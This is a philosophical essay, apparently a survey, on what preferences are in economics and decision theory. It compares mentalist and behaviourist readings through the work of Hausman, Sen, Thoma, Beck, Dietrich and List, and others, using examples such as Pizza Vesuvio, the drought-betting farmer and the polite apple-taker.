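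A *prisoner's dilemma* illustrates the point about game theory. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. They get £2 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets £3 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other player does, defecting pays £1 more. If players cared only about their own money, game theory would predict that both defect, but many people cooperate.

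Sen could say that such a player prefers to defect and cooperates out of commitment. But then we could no longer work out what she will do from her preferences and beliefs, and Hausman asks what else would determine it. He would include the commitment in her preferences. If betraying the other player is as bad for her as losing £2, then defecting is worth £1 to her when the other player cooperates and −£1 when the other player defects, while cooperating is worth £2 and £0 respectively. She ranks cooperating higher in both cases, so she isn't playing a prisoner's dilemma, even though the monetary payoffs are those of one.

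Lehtinen agrees that payoffs in games should include everything that motivates the players, but he doesn't think this refutes Sen. Game theorists also need a *solution concept*, a rule for working out how players with given preferences and beliefs will act. They could put commitment into that rule instead of into the preferences, although this would be hard to do formally.

Lehtinen also finds Hausman's treatment of one of Sen's examples implausible. Sen lowers the window shade on a plane so that a fellow passenger can play a silly computer game. According to Hausman, Sen accepts norms of courtesy, so lowering the shade is what he most prefers. Lehtinen replies that this would persuade only someone who already thinks preferences are total.

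Hausman has good reason to want a total ranking for predicting choices, but that doesn't show everyone should reserve the word "preference" for it. A psychologist who studies how commitment and self-interest conflict needs separate terms for them. Hausman himself accepts that his concept is a very poor tool for understanding deliberation.

### Angner's objections

Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), argues that preferences in economics are not total comparative evaluations, and that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference. They can let the axioms and their use of the word in predictions and explanations give it whatever meaning it needs. Angner points out that leading economists after the Second World War treated preferences as primitive and refused to explain them in terms of anything subjective. He credits Hausman with a useful model of the theory,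 by which he seems to mean that Hausman has described one thing preferences could be, not what they really are.

Hausman accepts that Samuelson and others said such things, but he thinks they misdescribed their own practice. He also thinks that a bad definition does harm. If preferring something is just choosing it, then the answer to "Why did David choose this?" is always "Because he preferred it." Economists avoid such empty explanations by deriving preferences between actions from preferences between their consequences and beliefs about how likely those consequences are. Decancq describes this as deriving *final* preferences from *distal* ones. The guest may rank tea above coffee late at night because she would rather sleep than lie awake and believes that coffee keeps her up. Decancq wonders whether this only shifts the problem to distal preferences, which economists take as given.

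This is a good reply to anyone who defines preference as choice, but Angner proposes no definition. An economist can derive final preferences from distal ones as long as both are rankings that combine with beliefs in the right way, and she may already know from the axioms that they are.

Angner also objects that Hausman's account demands too much thinking. He takes Hausman to be committed to the theory that people form preferences by weighing up their partial evaluations until they have ranked everything. According to Angner, economists' own models of how preferences form and change contain no such process, and cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that people evaluate options this way. Hausman did write in 2012 that an agent whose partial evaluations conflict "must adjudicate" between them to construct a total ranking.

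Hausman replies that he meant only that if people had complete and transitive rankings of all the options they might face, they would have needed an extraordinary process of weighing to form them. People don't have such rankings, so there is no such process for economists to describe. He concedes that some of his wording supported Angner's reading. When he calls preferences evaluations, he means only that they are "rankings that influence choices". This implies nothing about where the rankings come from, or how stable, complex or rational they are.

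### What is left of "evaluation"

On the 2012 account, someone who prefers tea to coffee judges tea to be better. The 2024 definition mentions neither judgement nor betterness. It still rules out a mere choice ordering, because a summary of the guest's choices cannot influence them. But it seems to let in rankings that nobody would call evaluations. A guest who can't be bothered to think about drinks might habitually take whichever comes first in the alphabet. She remembers the order coffee, tea, water, and it influences what she chooses. The 2024 definition counts this ranking as an evaluation, although she doesn't think coffee is better than tea.

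Hausman could answer that a total evaluation depends on the considerations an agent finds relevant (a phrase he repeats from his book), and that this guest doesn't find the alphabet relevant. But finding something relevant is a kind of judgement, so "evaluation" would again mean more than a ranking that influences choice.

The phrase also fits badly with how he explains "total" in the same reply, where he says that *all* factors that influence choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, do so by influencing preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Dennis Stampe in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and this belief, perhaps through nerves, disposes her to serve that way. She doesn't want to double-fault. But nerves are neither a belief nor a constraint, so if they influence her choice, it follows that she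 prefers the serve she dreads. Hausman had allowed in 2012 that a total ranking may fail to determine choice if there is "a blunder in execution". We can call the serve a blunder only if we already have some idea of what she was trying to do, and we can't get that from a list of everything that influenced her.

Hausman still maintains that human preferences are mental. He argued in 2024 that a preference is a disposition to choose something if one believes it is available, and that such a disposition is mental because it depends on belief. An agent can have this disposition without thinking that anything is better than anything else. Hausman also grants Guala's point that committees, other animals and robots may have such dispositions, though with different causes from ours.

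On this view a preference is a motive, not a belief or a feeling. People can have preferences they never act on, because they never face the choice or wrongly think an option is unavailable. But they can't knowingly choose what they prefer less. Suppose the guest wants to sleep and judges at midnight that tea would be better, but she craves coffee and takes it. Her craving influenced her choice, so she preferred the coffee. According to Lehtinen, Hausman recognises that economists can't discuss weakness of will using their concept of preference, but thinks they are justified in using it anyway.

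### Preference as judgement

Bradley holds that to prefer tea to coffee is to judge, all things considered, that tea is better, where this judgement takes the form of a disposition to choose tea when both are available. People can have either the judgement or the disposition without the other, but Bradley wouldn't call either alone a preference.

Bradley includes judgement because we hold preferences to standards of consistency, and judgements can be criticised for failing them. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but it makes no sense to call it irrational for doing so. If preferences were only dispositions to choose, we would need some further reason to criticise a person whose preferences run in a circle. The disposition explains why preferences lead to choices. It also settles that "better" means more worth choosing. The guest may judge coffee to be the finer drink without judging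 it the one to choose at midnight.

On this account a preference is both a belief-like state and a motive, and it need not involve any feeling. The account also allows the guest to act against her preference. Her disposition to choose tea can persist while strong emotion or a mistake prevents her from acting on it, just as sugar is still soluble when the water around it is frozen. If her craving only kept her from acting on that disposition, she preferred tea even though she took coffee. But she may have judged tea better without being disposed to choose it, in which case she didn't prefer it. To tell which, we would need to know what she does when the craving has passed. Bradley also counts preferences about things nobody can choose, such as whether one's grandchildren have happy lives.

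A simpler view drops the disposition and identifies preference with the judgement alone. On this view, the guest prefers tea even if the thought of it doesn't move her at all. Anyone who takes this view needs a separate explanation of why people usually choose what they prefer. One possibility is that rational people act on their judgements about what is best. Another, which the encyclopedia attributes to several philosophers, is that such a judgement can motivate action without any desire.

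Both versions are hard to apply to people who haven't thought about their options. Someone who reaches for tea every morning without considering anything else may never have judged it better than coffee. If a judgement has to be conscious, she has no preference, and most of us have far fewer preferences than we suppose. We could say instead that she prefers whatever her reasons support, even if she has never drawn that conclusion. But then she could have a preference that she is unaware of and that has never affected what she does.

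### Preference as strength of desire

Other philosophers, including Pettit, define preference in terms of desire. On this view, someone prefers a prospect to the degree that she desires it, so to prefer tea to coffee is to desire tea more. The comparison follows from the strength of each desire, whereas Bradley treats comparisons as more basic than degrees.

The strength of a desire is hard to define. A stronger desire might be one that does more to move a person or one that she feels more intensely, and she may act on the desire she feels less intensely. A father who gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby may feel an intense longing to stay in bed and hardly any urge to leave it. If strength is the power to move him, he wanted to get up more, and his preference is a motive. He can then hardly ever act against his preference, since his actions will normally show which desire was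 stronger. If strength is intensity, his preference is a feeling, and he acted against it when he got up.

He might settle the matter by judging that he most wants to look after the baby. But if his judgement determines which desire counts as stronger, this account is no longer a clear alternative to Bradley's.

Intensity of feeling is also a poor measure of other attitudes. Ramsey remarked that people often have almost no feeling about the beliefs they hold most strongly, because they take them for granted. He and Savage proposed to measure belief by how a person would act in hypothetical situations. But as Bradley points out, we can't observe what we would do in a situation that hasn't arisen, so we have to rely on introspection for that too.

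## Can choices alone show what someone prefers?

Tony and Vincent both have dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio and believes both restaurants are open. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better but wrongly believes it is closed tonight. Guala uses this example to show that preferences cannot be the same thing as choices. A record of where they eat would be the same for both men, although their preferences are opposite. Watching them for longer may not help, since Tony will keep going to Pizza Bella Napoli as long as he thinks Pizza Vesuvio is closed.

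Philosophers call this the *argument from belief*. Samuelson's theory of demand avoided the problem because, as Guala notes, it assumed that buyers know exactly what they are choosing. Without that assumption, we can easily infer the wrong preference from a choice. In Beck's example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who concludes that Sam prefers a spoonful of wasabi to none will make bad predictions about what she eats next.

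If we know what Tony believes, we can infer his preferences from his choice. We can also use his preferences to infer his beliefs. If we know that he loves Pizza Vesuvio and see him walk past it, for example, we can infer that he thinks it is closed. Since each inference relies on what the other is meant to establish, Guala concludes that a behaviourist, who wants to start from choices alone, would be reasoning in a circle.

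A mentalist can solve this problem by asking Tony why he walked past. A behaviourist might hope to solve it by collecting more choices, since two unknowns that can't be worked out separately can sometimes be worked out together. Savage's theorem seems to do this, because it derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences between acts.

### Bets and the value of money

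Suppose a farmer can have either a ticket that pays £10 if there is a drought this summer or one that pays £10 if there isn't, and she doesn't mind which she gets. By Savage's method, she treats drought and no drought as equally likely.

But she may need money more in a drought, when her crop has failed. Then she could think a drought unlikely and still value the two tickets equally. Her utility is *state-dependent* if how much an outcome is worth to her depends on which state of the world she is in. Let *p* be the probability she gives to a state, *w* the weight she puts on money in that state, and *v*(*x*) the ordinary value of *x* pounds. A ticket that pays *x* in a drought and *y* otherwise is then worth

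*p*(drought) × *w*(drought) × *v*(*x*) + *p*(no drought) × *w*(no drought) × *v*(*y*).

Here are two possible farmers:

| | Probability of drought, no drought | Weight on money in drought, no drought | Probability × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the chances are even | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Thinks a drought is unlikely | 0.25, 0.75 | 2, 2/3 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both value every ticket at 0.5*v*(*x*) + 0.5*v*(*y*), so they make the same choice between any two tickets. These choices depend only on the products in the last column. For any other probabilities above zero, we could find weights that give the same products.

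Watching her learn something doesn't help. Suppose each farmer hears a forecast that is three times as likely before a drought as before a wet summer. The farmer who thought the two equally likely now gives a drought a probability of 0.75, and the one who thought a drought unlikely gives it 0.5. Multiplying each farmer's probabilities for a drought and a wet summer by her weights gives 0.75 and 0.25 for the first farmer, and 1 and 1/3 for the second. For both, money in a drought now counts three times as much as money in a wet summer, so they still make the same bets.

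Savage gets a single answer by considering only descriptions on which an outcome has the same utility in every state. Both farmers' choices meet his axioms, so his method assigns both a probability of 0.5, which is wrong for one of them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) note in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems cannot correctly represent agents with state-dependent utilities, which we arguably are. Treating "£10 during a drought" and "£10 in a wet summer" as different outcomes creates another problem, because Savage's acts would then include one that yields £10-during-a-drought if there is no drought, which makes no sense.

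Economists usually fill this gap with an assumption about what the person values. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* discusses someone who keeps betting that a run of identical coin flips is about to end. We could say that she likes betting on changes. But under the "painfully reasonable assumption" that the value of money to her doesn't depend on coin flips, she is making a mistake, the gambler's fallacy of thinking that the other side is due. The same assumption would be easy to doubt if she were betting on droughts. In both cases, we cannot get the assumption from her bets.

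A behaviourist could reply that there is nothing beyond the choices to discover. Thoma extends her behavioural reading of preference to utility and probability, so that they only redescribe choices. If so, both lines of the table summarise the same bets equally well, and it would be a mistake to ask which is true. But people ordinarily ask whether a farmer expects a drought, and on this reading "probability" no longer refers to how strongly she expects one.

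### What a representation theorem establishes

Many philosophers have hoped to use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. On this view, an agent's degree of belief in a drought is whatever probability the theorem assigns to it, given her preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this cannot work. They treat preferences as behavioural dispositions, so their argument doesn't start from assumptions that a behaviourist would reject.

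A theorem of this kind shows only that we can describe an agent whose preferences meet the axioms as maximising expected utility. We can also describe a bank machine as a human teller who never tires, but it isn't one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow on the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident he knows how, yet he is still disposed to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, which no longer describe his state of mind.

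Some readers will think this case is impossible, because anyone who reliably protects Adler must want her to be safe. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this reason is a further claim about how desires connect to behaviour. The theorem doesn't supply that claim, so anyone who wants to use the theorem to define belief and utility has to add it, either as a claim about how people work or as a definition.

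As a description of how people behave, the claim that they maximise utility faces a lot of contrary evidence. Many of us would drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Perhaps people enjoy a bargain more when it is a large share of the price. But if we adjust their utilities to include every such impulse and habit, utility becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

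Meacham and Weisberg answer the defense that expected utility is a good approximation by arguing that other theories of the same sort approximate people's choices better, though they acknowledge that some researchers disagree. A weaker defense, that the theorem *would* describe our beliefs and utilities correctly if our preferences met the axioms, lacks support. We have no evidence about what people with such preferences would be like, and they might have state-dependent utilities, as one of the farmers does.

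If degrees of belief and utilities are defined in terms of preferences, no evidence can count against the connection between them. But then people who violate the axioms of expected utility theory, as most of us do, have no degrees of belief or utilities in this sense. Anyone who does have such utilities automatically maximises expected utility, so there is no point in telling her that she ought to.

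I think a theorem could still help here if we already had good reason to believe that a particular agent compares options by expected utility and values money equally in all states.

In that case we could tell from her bets how likely she thinks a drought is. But we would have to get the reason from something other than her bets.

### Describing the options

Choices can also mislead us when people know exactly what is on offer, because we may describe the options differently from how they see them. In one of Sen's examples, a basket holds one apple, and a polite guest leaves it for someone else. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. So she takes an apple when she can have either of two apples or nothing, but rejects the same apple when she can have only that apple or nothing. This violates condition alpha, and no ranking of the two apples and taking nothing fits both choices.

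In another of Sen's examples, someone would accept an invitation to tea at the house of a distant acquaintance. If the acquaintance also offered her cocaine, she would go home, because she would have learned something about him from the menu. Both examples are cases of *menu dependence*, in which a person's choice between two options depends on what else is available. Neither person seems confused, so violating alpha isn't always a sign of bad reasoning.

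The polite guest's choices are consistent if we describe her options in more detail. She prefers taking an apple when another remains to taking nothing, and prefers taking nothing to taking the last apple. Both of her choices then fit a single, sensible ranking.

If we may add any detail we like, though, every record of choices becomes consistent. Suppose an agent chooses tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. If "tea when coffee is the alternative" and "tea when water is the alternative" are different options, her three menus contain six options and none appears twice, so her choices cannot conflict. Anna's choices also become consistent if a bundle bought at one set of prices is a different option from the same bundle at another. But we can no longer predict what either of them will choose from a new menu, because it will contain no option they have faced before.

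John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home after turning down the Alps is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, so Maurice's preferences don't run in a circle. Otherwise, the two count as the same outcome and his preferences are circular. An agent with circular preferences is therefore still inconsistent if she has no reason to care which option she turned down.

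This keeps the axioms from being empty, but it requires us to know what it is rational to care about before we can tell whether someone is consistent. Philosophers who think that reason cannot criticise our basic desires won't accept this. James Dreier instead lets the agent's own motives determine which differences count. But then we have to find out what matters to her, and if our only evidence is her choices, we can take every apparent inconsistency as a sign that something else mattered, and the axioms are empty again.

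An economist could try to limit redescription without asking about reasons or motives by accepting a new description only if it helps to predict other choices. "The last one" would pass this test if the guest also leaves the last biscuit and the last slice of cake, whereas "tea when coffee is the alternative" only fits the original choice. This rule seems workable for someone who just wants to predict choices, but it doesn't show whether the guest is being considerate or is afraid of looking greedy.

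### Outcomes outside a person's choice

If we describe options finely enough to include what the person turned down, a complete ranking includes comparisons that nobody could make by choosing. Maurice, for example, cannot choose between staying at home after turning down the Alps and staying at home after turning down Rome, because no menu contains both. Hausman argues that game theory needs such comparisons even when we describe outcomes in the ordinary way.

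Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to open a café opposite Omar's. If she opens it, Omar can either share the customers or start a price war. Nadia would most like to share the customers, but would rather stay away than have a price war. To model this as a game, we need to give Nadia a utility for each of the three outcomes, but only Omar can choose between sharing and a price war. If preferences are choices among the options a person actually has, Nadia has no preference between those two outcomes. And if she stays away because she expects a price war, Omar never gets to show whether he would have started one.

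Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders had mistaken a reasonable demand that economics be testable for a demand that economists never mention subjective states. *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* also argues that economic models have to include mental preferences as well as observed choices. Voting raises the same problem as games. A voter's preference about who wins helps to explain her vote, but she cannot choose the winner. Hausman points out that how she voted between two earlier candidates helps us predict her next vote only if we can infer from it something about which policies and personalities she prefers.

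A behaviourist who allows hypothetical choices can recover Nadia's ranking. Nadia would open the café if she were sure that Omar would share, and she would stay away if she were sure of a price war. So she ranks sharing above staying away, and staying away above a price war. Hausman's argument is therefore decisive only against the view that preferences are *actual* choices. But this method relies on what Nadia believes about Omar, so the argument from belief applies again.

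We might avoid mentioning Nadia's beliefs by asking what she would choose if the decision between sharing and a price war were hers. This works for Nadia, but not for everyone, because people can care about who does the choosing. The polite guest would leave the last apple if it were up to her, but she may be delighted if the host hands it to her. We would then be wrong to infer from her choice that she would rather not get the apple.

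### Preference as choice among believed options

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists cannot do without beliefs, but she argues that they need them only to describe the options. She calls this a limited mentalism. To say that someone prefers A to B still means only that she does or would choose A over B from some specified menu. As Beck reports her view, the description of the options has to meet two conditions:

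- It is consistent with what the agent believes about the nature and consequences of her possible actions, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other.
- It includes any feature that makes a difference to what she chooses, depending on whether she believes the feature is present.

On this account, Tony chose from a menu that didn't include dinner at Pizza Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't show that he prefers Pizza Bella Napoli to it. Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado cream. The polite guest's options specify whether an apple is the last one, because that affects whether she takes it. The same approach would help with the farmer, because if we already know that she gives a drought a probability of 0.25, we can infer from her bets that money is worth three times as much to her in a drought as otherwise.

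Guala had considered a similar proposal, on which beliefs are part of the background conditions of a choice. He called it sensible and scientifically correct, but thought it defeated the purpose of behaviourism, which was to eliminate psychological concepts. Thoma, however, thinks the main attraction of revealed preference theory is that economists can leave open what causes people's choices, which can be habit, long deliberation, impulse or a sense of obligation. Researchers also apply the theory to rats and pigeons. An economist can say which places Tony thinks are open without saying why he likes Pizza Vesuvio. So Guala's objection works against economists who want to use only choices as evidence, but not against Thoma, who gives up that restriction.

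Giving it up creates problems. Hausman points out that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice. Vincent chose Pizza Bella Napoli when he could have gone to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony chose it believing he couldn't go to Pizza Vesuvio. We cannot see this difference by watching them. Hausman also argues that to find out what people believe, we have to rely on assumptions about what they want, which means assuming mentalist preferences. He grants that Thoma could reply that it isn't an economist's job to explain how we know what people believe. This reply is fair enough when an economist assumes that shoppers can read price labels, but it is less convincing when the beliefs are themselves in dispute, as the farmer's are.

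### Beck's and Hausman's replies

Beck objects to Thoma's condition about features that make a difference. Tony believes many things about a restaurant, such as the colour of its door, and Thoma would include only those that affect his choices. Beck asks why these features matter and the others don't. The obvious answer is that Tony's preferences, or whatever motivates him, respond to them. But then Thoma is using information about motives after all. Economists who followed her proposal would look for exactly the same facts as if they followed Dreier's, or a later one by Roberto Fumagalli, who allows a factor into the description of an option if we can show that the agent's preferences track it.

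This objection seems to me weaker than Beck suggests.

An experimenter could repaint the door and then raise the price, and find that only the price makes a difference to Tony. She would learn which features affect his choices without learning what motivates him. Beck is right that the experimenter and Dreier would collect the same facts, but it doesn't follow that the experimenter has to interpret them as facts about motives. She still couldn't explain why Tony responds to the price and not the door. Economists need that explanation only if they use preferences to explain choices rather than just to summarise them.

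Another problem with the condition is that it would make the circular chooser consistent. Whether she takes tea depends partly on whether water is the alternative, so the condition, as Beck states it, would require us to include this in the description of her options. Thoma could exclude features that concern only what else is on the menu, but that would also exclude whether an apple is the last one. Thoma therefore seems to need some further limit, such as Broome's, Dreier's or the test of predicting other choices. Only the prediction test avoids judgements about the agent's reasons or motives.

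Hausman's objection concerns the words "does or would choose". He has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. If preferring the toast means having chosen it over the bran flakes, he doesn't prefer it. If it means never having chosen the bran flakes when toast was available, he does prefer it, but by the same definition he also prefers the bran flakes. We cannot conclude anything about his breakfast preferences from his never having faced the choice.

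So Thoma needs hypothetical choices, and Hausman points out that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about what someone would choose, not an actual choice. To predict that he would take the toast, we have to attribute to him a current disposition to take it if he believed he could have either. On Hausman's account, that disposition is already a mentalist preference.

Hausman is right that Thoma has to attribute more to people than their behaviour so far. She also needs their beliefs and their dispositions to choose. These may be enough for a preference on Hausman's own definition, which asks only for a ranking that influences choice. But they aren't enough for a comparative evaluation in any richer sense, because Bea could have such dispositions while only ever splitting her money in half.

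## Do preferences explain choices or only summarise them?

If someone asks why the guest took tea, the natural answer is that she preferred it. But if preferring tea just is choosing it, this means only that she took tea because she took tea, and nothing can cause itself. Economists often cite preferences as causes of what people do, and behaviourists seem unable to make sense of this. Beck counts this *causal objection* and the argument from belief as the two standard objections to behaviourism.

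### Economics without minds

A behaviourist can answer that economists don't need such explanations. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this position in 2008, in a paper called *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims about economic science to them:

- Only evidence about people's choices should count for or against an economic theory.
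- The content of a theory consists entirely of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory.
- Economists should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

Suppose an economist wants to forecast how a tax on tea will affect sales. Some shoppers buy tea from habit, some after reading about its health effects, and some because a friend is visiting. She needs to know how much tea they will buy at the new price. If two theories agree about every purchase at every price, they yield the same forecast, and brain scan evidence that supported one theory over the other couldn't improve that forecast. She also has good reason to leave open how people decide, because psychologists disagree about it, as Thoma observes.

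On this view, preferences don't cause choices, but economists lose nothing as a result. Gul and Pesendorfer can still talk about preferences in the ordinary sense when they aren't doing economics, as an economist does when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine.

Dietrich and List reject all three claims. Scientists have often found new kinds of evidence as their instruments improved, and Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to refuse such evidence. Even if choices were the only evidence, economic theories could still be about something else, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans but have theories about how people lived. Whether people maximise anything is an empirical matter. Herbert Simon's theory that people settle for an option that is good enough may be wrong, but we can't rule it out by deciding in advance what an economic theory should look like.

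The claim about content matters most for explanation. It implies that the two accounts of how Bea shops, by comparing bundles or by splitting her money in half, are a single economic theory. An economist can consistently leave the difference to psychologists, but then she cannot explain why Bea bought what she did.

### Explaining a choice by its pattern

Other behaviourists think preferences do explain choices. Vredenburgh (2019), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, distinguishes the complaint that explaining choices by choices is circular from the complaint that a good theory should, other things being equal, give causes. She argues that both rely on a view of explanation that a revealed preference theorist should reject. She recommends the *unificationist* view, on which we explain facts by showing how they fit together.

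This partly answers the charge of circularity. The guest's choice on Friday is a single event, whereas her preference is a pattern that covers many menus over many years. If we learn that she takes tea whenever the alternative is coffee, we know that Friday was not a one-off. Thoma finds the same idea in an early defender of revealed preference, who in 1949 compared the economist's preference map to a map of England. He argued that the map does explain the terrain, even though we draw it by looking only at the terrain.

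A ranking that only summarises choices probably doesn't explain them. A sailor with a good tide table can see that tonight's high water belongs to a regular pattern and can predict tomorrow's, but she still doesn't know why the sea rises. Someone who thinks that explaining is unifying could reply that the theory of gravity explains the tides because it unifies them with falling apples and the orbits of planets. But by that standard, explaining a guest's choices of drinks would require unifying them with more than her other choices of drinks, and the obvious candidates are facts about what the guest wants and feels.

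Some behaviourists argue that patterns of choice are causes after all. Beck discusses a version of this argument that Carl Craver and Anna Alexandrova suggested and Vredenburgh took up. It uses the *interventionist* account of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. The intervention must change X alone and cut it off from its usual causes. In this sense, one choice can cause another. For example, if someone had stopped Beck from turning on the gas, he wouldn't have chosen to light it.

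But a behaviourist needs the choices that make up a preference to cause one another. According to the independence axiom, someone who takes coffee over tea also takes an even chance of coffee over an even chance of tea. If we intervene only on the first choice, by jogging her arm so that her hand lands on the tea, whatever made her reach for the coffee hasn't changed, so she will presumably still pick the gamble on coffee. We could change both choices by putting her off coffee, but that would be intervening on something behind her choices, and the behaviourist denies that preferences lie behind choices. Beck concludes that the first choice doesn't cause the second and that both have a common cause.

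Beck finds another of Vredenburgh's suggestions more plausible. On this suggestion, to have a preference is for a set of statements about which option the agent chooses in each context to be true, so we can change what she chooses by changing the context. Beck accepts that contexts affect choices, but he doubts that this captures what social scientists mean when they cite preferences. His example is Cristina Bicchieri's research on social norms. She holds that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to follow it too. A behaviourist could treat these expectations as part of the context.

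Beck borrows a case from Guala to show what this leaves out. Neither Tony nor Vincent gives money towards the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will contribute, and he is sorry that the fair won't happen. Vincent hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would give if others did, even before anyone has seen him do so. On a mentalist view, his regret is evidence of this because he wants the fair to happen, which both makes him sorry and would make him contribute. A behaviourist may have noticed that people who express regret often behave differently once others join in. She could then predict that Tony would give, but she couldn't explain why the regret and the change in behaviour go together.

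### Preferences as posits

If preferences are to be causes, something in the agent has to correspond to them. Dietrich and List argue that economists already have good reason to believe in such states. Nobody has seen an electron directly. Physicists see the trail it leaves in a cloud chamber, and they believe in electrons because their best theories refer to them. Dietrich and List apply the same standard to preferences:

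1. Our best theories of economic choice include relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally treat what our best theories posit as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

So we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. They are mental because beliefs represent the world to the agent and preferences motivate her to act. A strict functionalist holds that to be a mental state is just to play a role like these. Dietrich and List need only the weaker claim that playing such a role is a good sign that something is a mental state. They also allow that a real preference may be messier than the ranking in an economist's model, just as a real volcano is messier than a geologist's model of it.

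Dietrich and List's view doesn't require economists to study the brain. When a cat walks into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food, we can explain this by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food there. A complete account of its nerves and muscles would be impractically long, and most of the detail would make no difference to where the cat went. Dietrich and List therefore agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that neuroscience shouldn't replace economics. But they think Gul and Pesendorfer mistakenly treat mind and brain as the same thing, and so take a good argument against bringing neuroscience into economics as a reason to exclude mental states too.

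The weak point of the argument is the first premise. Economists also use models that refer to the average household, and nobody infers that a household with 1.8 children exists. "The average household" is shorthand for facts about many households. A behaviourist treats the ranking in a model of choice as the same kind of shorthand, so she can accept the theory and deny that it posits anything behind the choices. Dietrich and List themselves grant that when a person's choices fit exactly one ranking and involve no risk, whether the ranking is anything more than the choices is mainly a metaphysical question. To show that preferences are more like electrons than like the average household, we need evidence that something in people plays the role that the theory gives to preferences.

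### Coffee before a meeting

Thoma argues that preferences in decision theory don't play the same role as desires in everyday psychology. In her example, she drinks coffee one day and tea before a meeting the next. Her flatmate's explanation is that she drank the coffee because she likes its taste and the tea because she wanted to stay calm. Both attitudes are *coarse-grained*, meaning that each concerns a single feature, such as the taste of coffee, and applies on many occasions.

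To fit a consistent ranking to her choices, the flatmate would have to describe the options in much more detail, including the caffeine, the meeting, how much milk is left, whether she is in a hurry, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present. She would then prefer coffee on a quiet morning with plenty of milk to some equally detailed alternative. Thoma calls attitudes to such options *fine-grained*, and raises two problems for the view that these attitudes are mental states that explain choices.

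One view is that preferences explain very little. Suppose a child swaps one picture card for another, and when we ask why, she says "because I preferred it". We would suspect her of making fun of us, because we wanted to know whether the new card completes a set, helps her win a game or is just prettier. It wouldn't help if she described the card and the situation in full, because we still wouldn't know whether she chose the card because of any given feature or in spite of it. We can often infer her coarse-grained desires from a pattern of swaps without assuming that she also has a fine-grained preference in her head.

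The other problem is that people often don't seem to have such attitudes. On a quiet morning, half asleep, Thoma makes coffee thinking only of how good it will taste. She never considers coffee-on-a-quiet-morning-with-plenty-of-milk. Her choices are still consistent, because the thought of a meeting would have stopped her if she'd had one. They are also intentional, and she makes them for a reason. Some psychologists model decisions as a process in which attention moves from one feature of an option to another until the running total passes a threshold, so the person never has to evaluate the option as a whole. A mentalist could say that an unconscious process weighs everything up. Thoma doesn't deny this, but she thinks the process could just as well end in a choice as in a preference. Adding a fine-grained preference between the weighing and the choice explains nothing more.

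Hausman replies that such preferences are an idealisation. An idealisation is useful when it at least roughly matches the real thing, but if Thoma is right about her mornings, she doesn't have even a rough ranking of fine-grained options. She has a liking for coffee and a tendency to notice meetings. Hausman could say that these together amount to a ranking that influences her choices, even though she has never consciously formed it, which would bring his view close to Beck's.

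Beck asks why everyday psychology should determine what counts as a preference. Cognitive scientists identify mental states by their role in cognitive science, so economists could identify preferences by their role in economics. In Thoma's case, the whole mechanism that leads her to coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings plays this role, even though she is aware of only part of it and part of it is inactive on a quiet morning. Beck also cites Christopher Clarke, a philosopher who has defended the behavioural reading, for the point that everyday desires are too vague to define a causal role. For example, someone may want the government to do more about climate change, but it is hard to say what they will do as a result.

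Thoma anticipates this reply and argues that if "her preference" just means whatever mechanism produces her choices, then saying she chose coffee because she preferred it only means that something made her choose coffee. Beck admits that this is a shallow explanation of a single choice, but he thinks preferences explain large sets of choices by narrowing down what could have caused them.

He compares this to what Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit call a *program explanation*. Suppose a lift won't move because it is overloaded. We haven't said which people and suitcases make up the weight, but we have ruled out a power cut and a jammed door, and we know that any other load of the same weight would have stopped the lift too. In the same way, to assign someone a utility function is to say that she has some mechanism capable of producing all the choices the function implies. If we have watched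 Thoma only on quiet mornings, a function that always puts coffee above tea fits everything we have seen. But it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, because her actual mechanism would lead her to choose tea before a meeting.

Beck thinks behaviourists can't give explanations like this. That is true of those who identify preferences with actual choices, but less clearly true of Thoma, who includes what a person would choose. On her view the function is also wrong, because Thoma would choose tea before a meeting. If we know what someone would choose in many situations, we can rule out any mechanism that would lead to different choices. The remaining difference is that Beck uses "preference" for the mechanism, while Thoma uses it for the pattern from which we infer that a mechanism exists.

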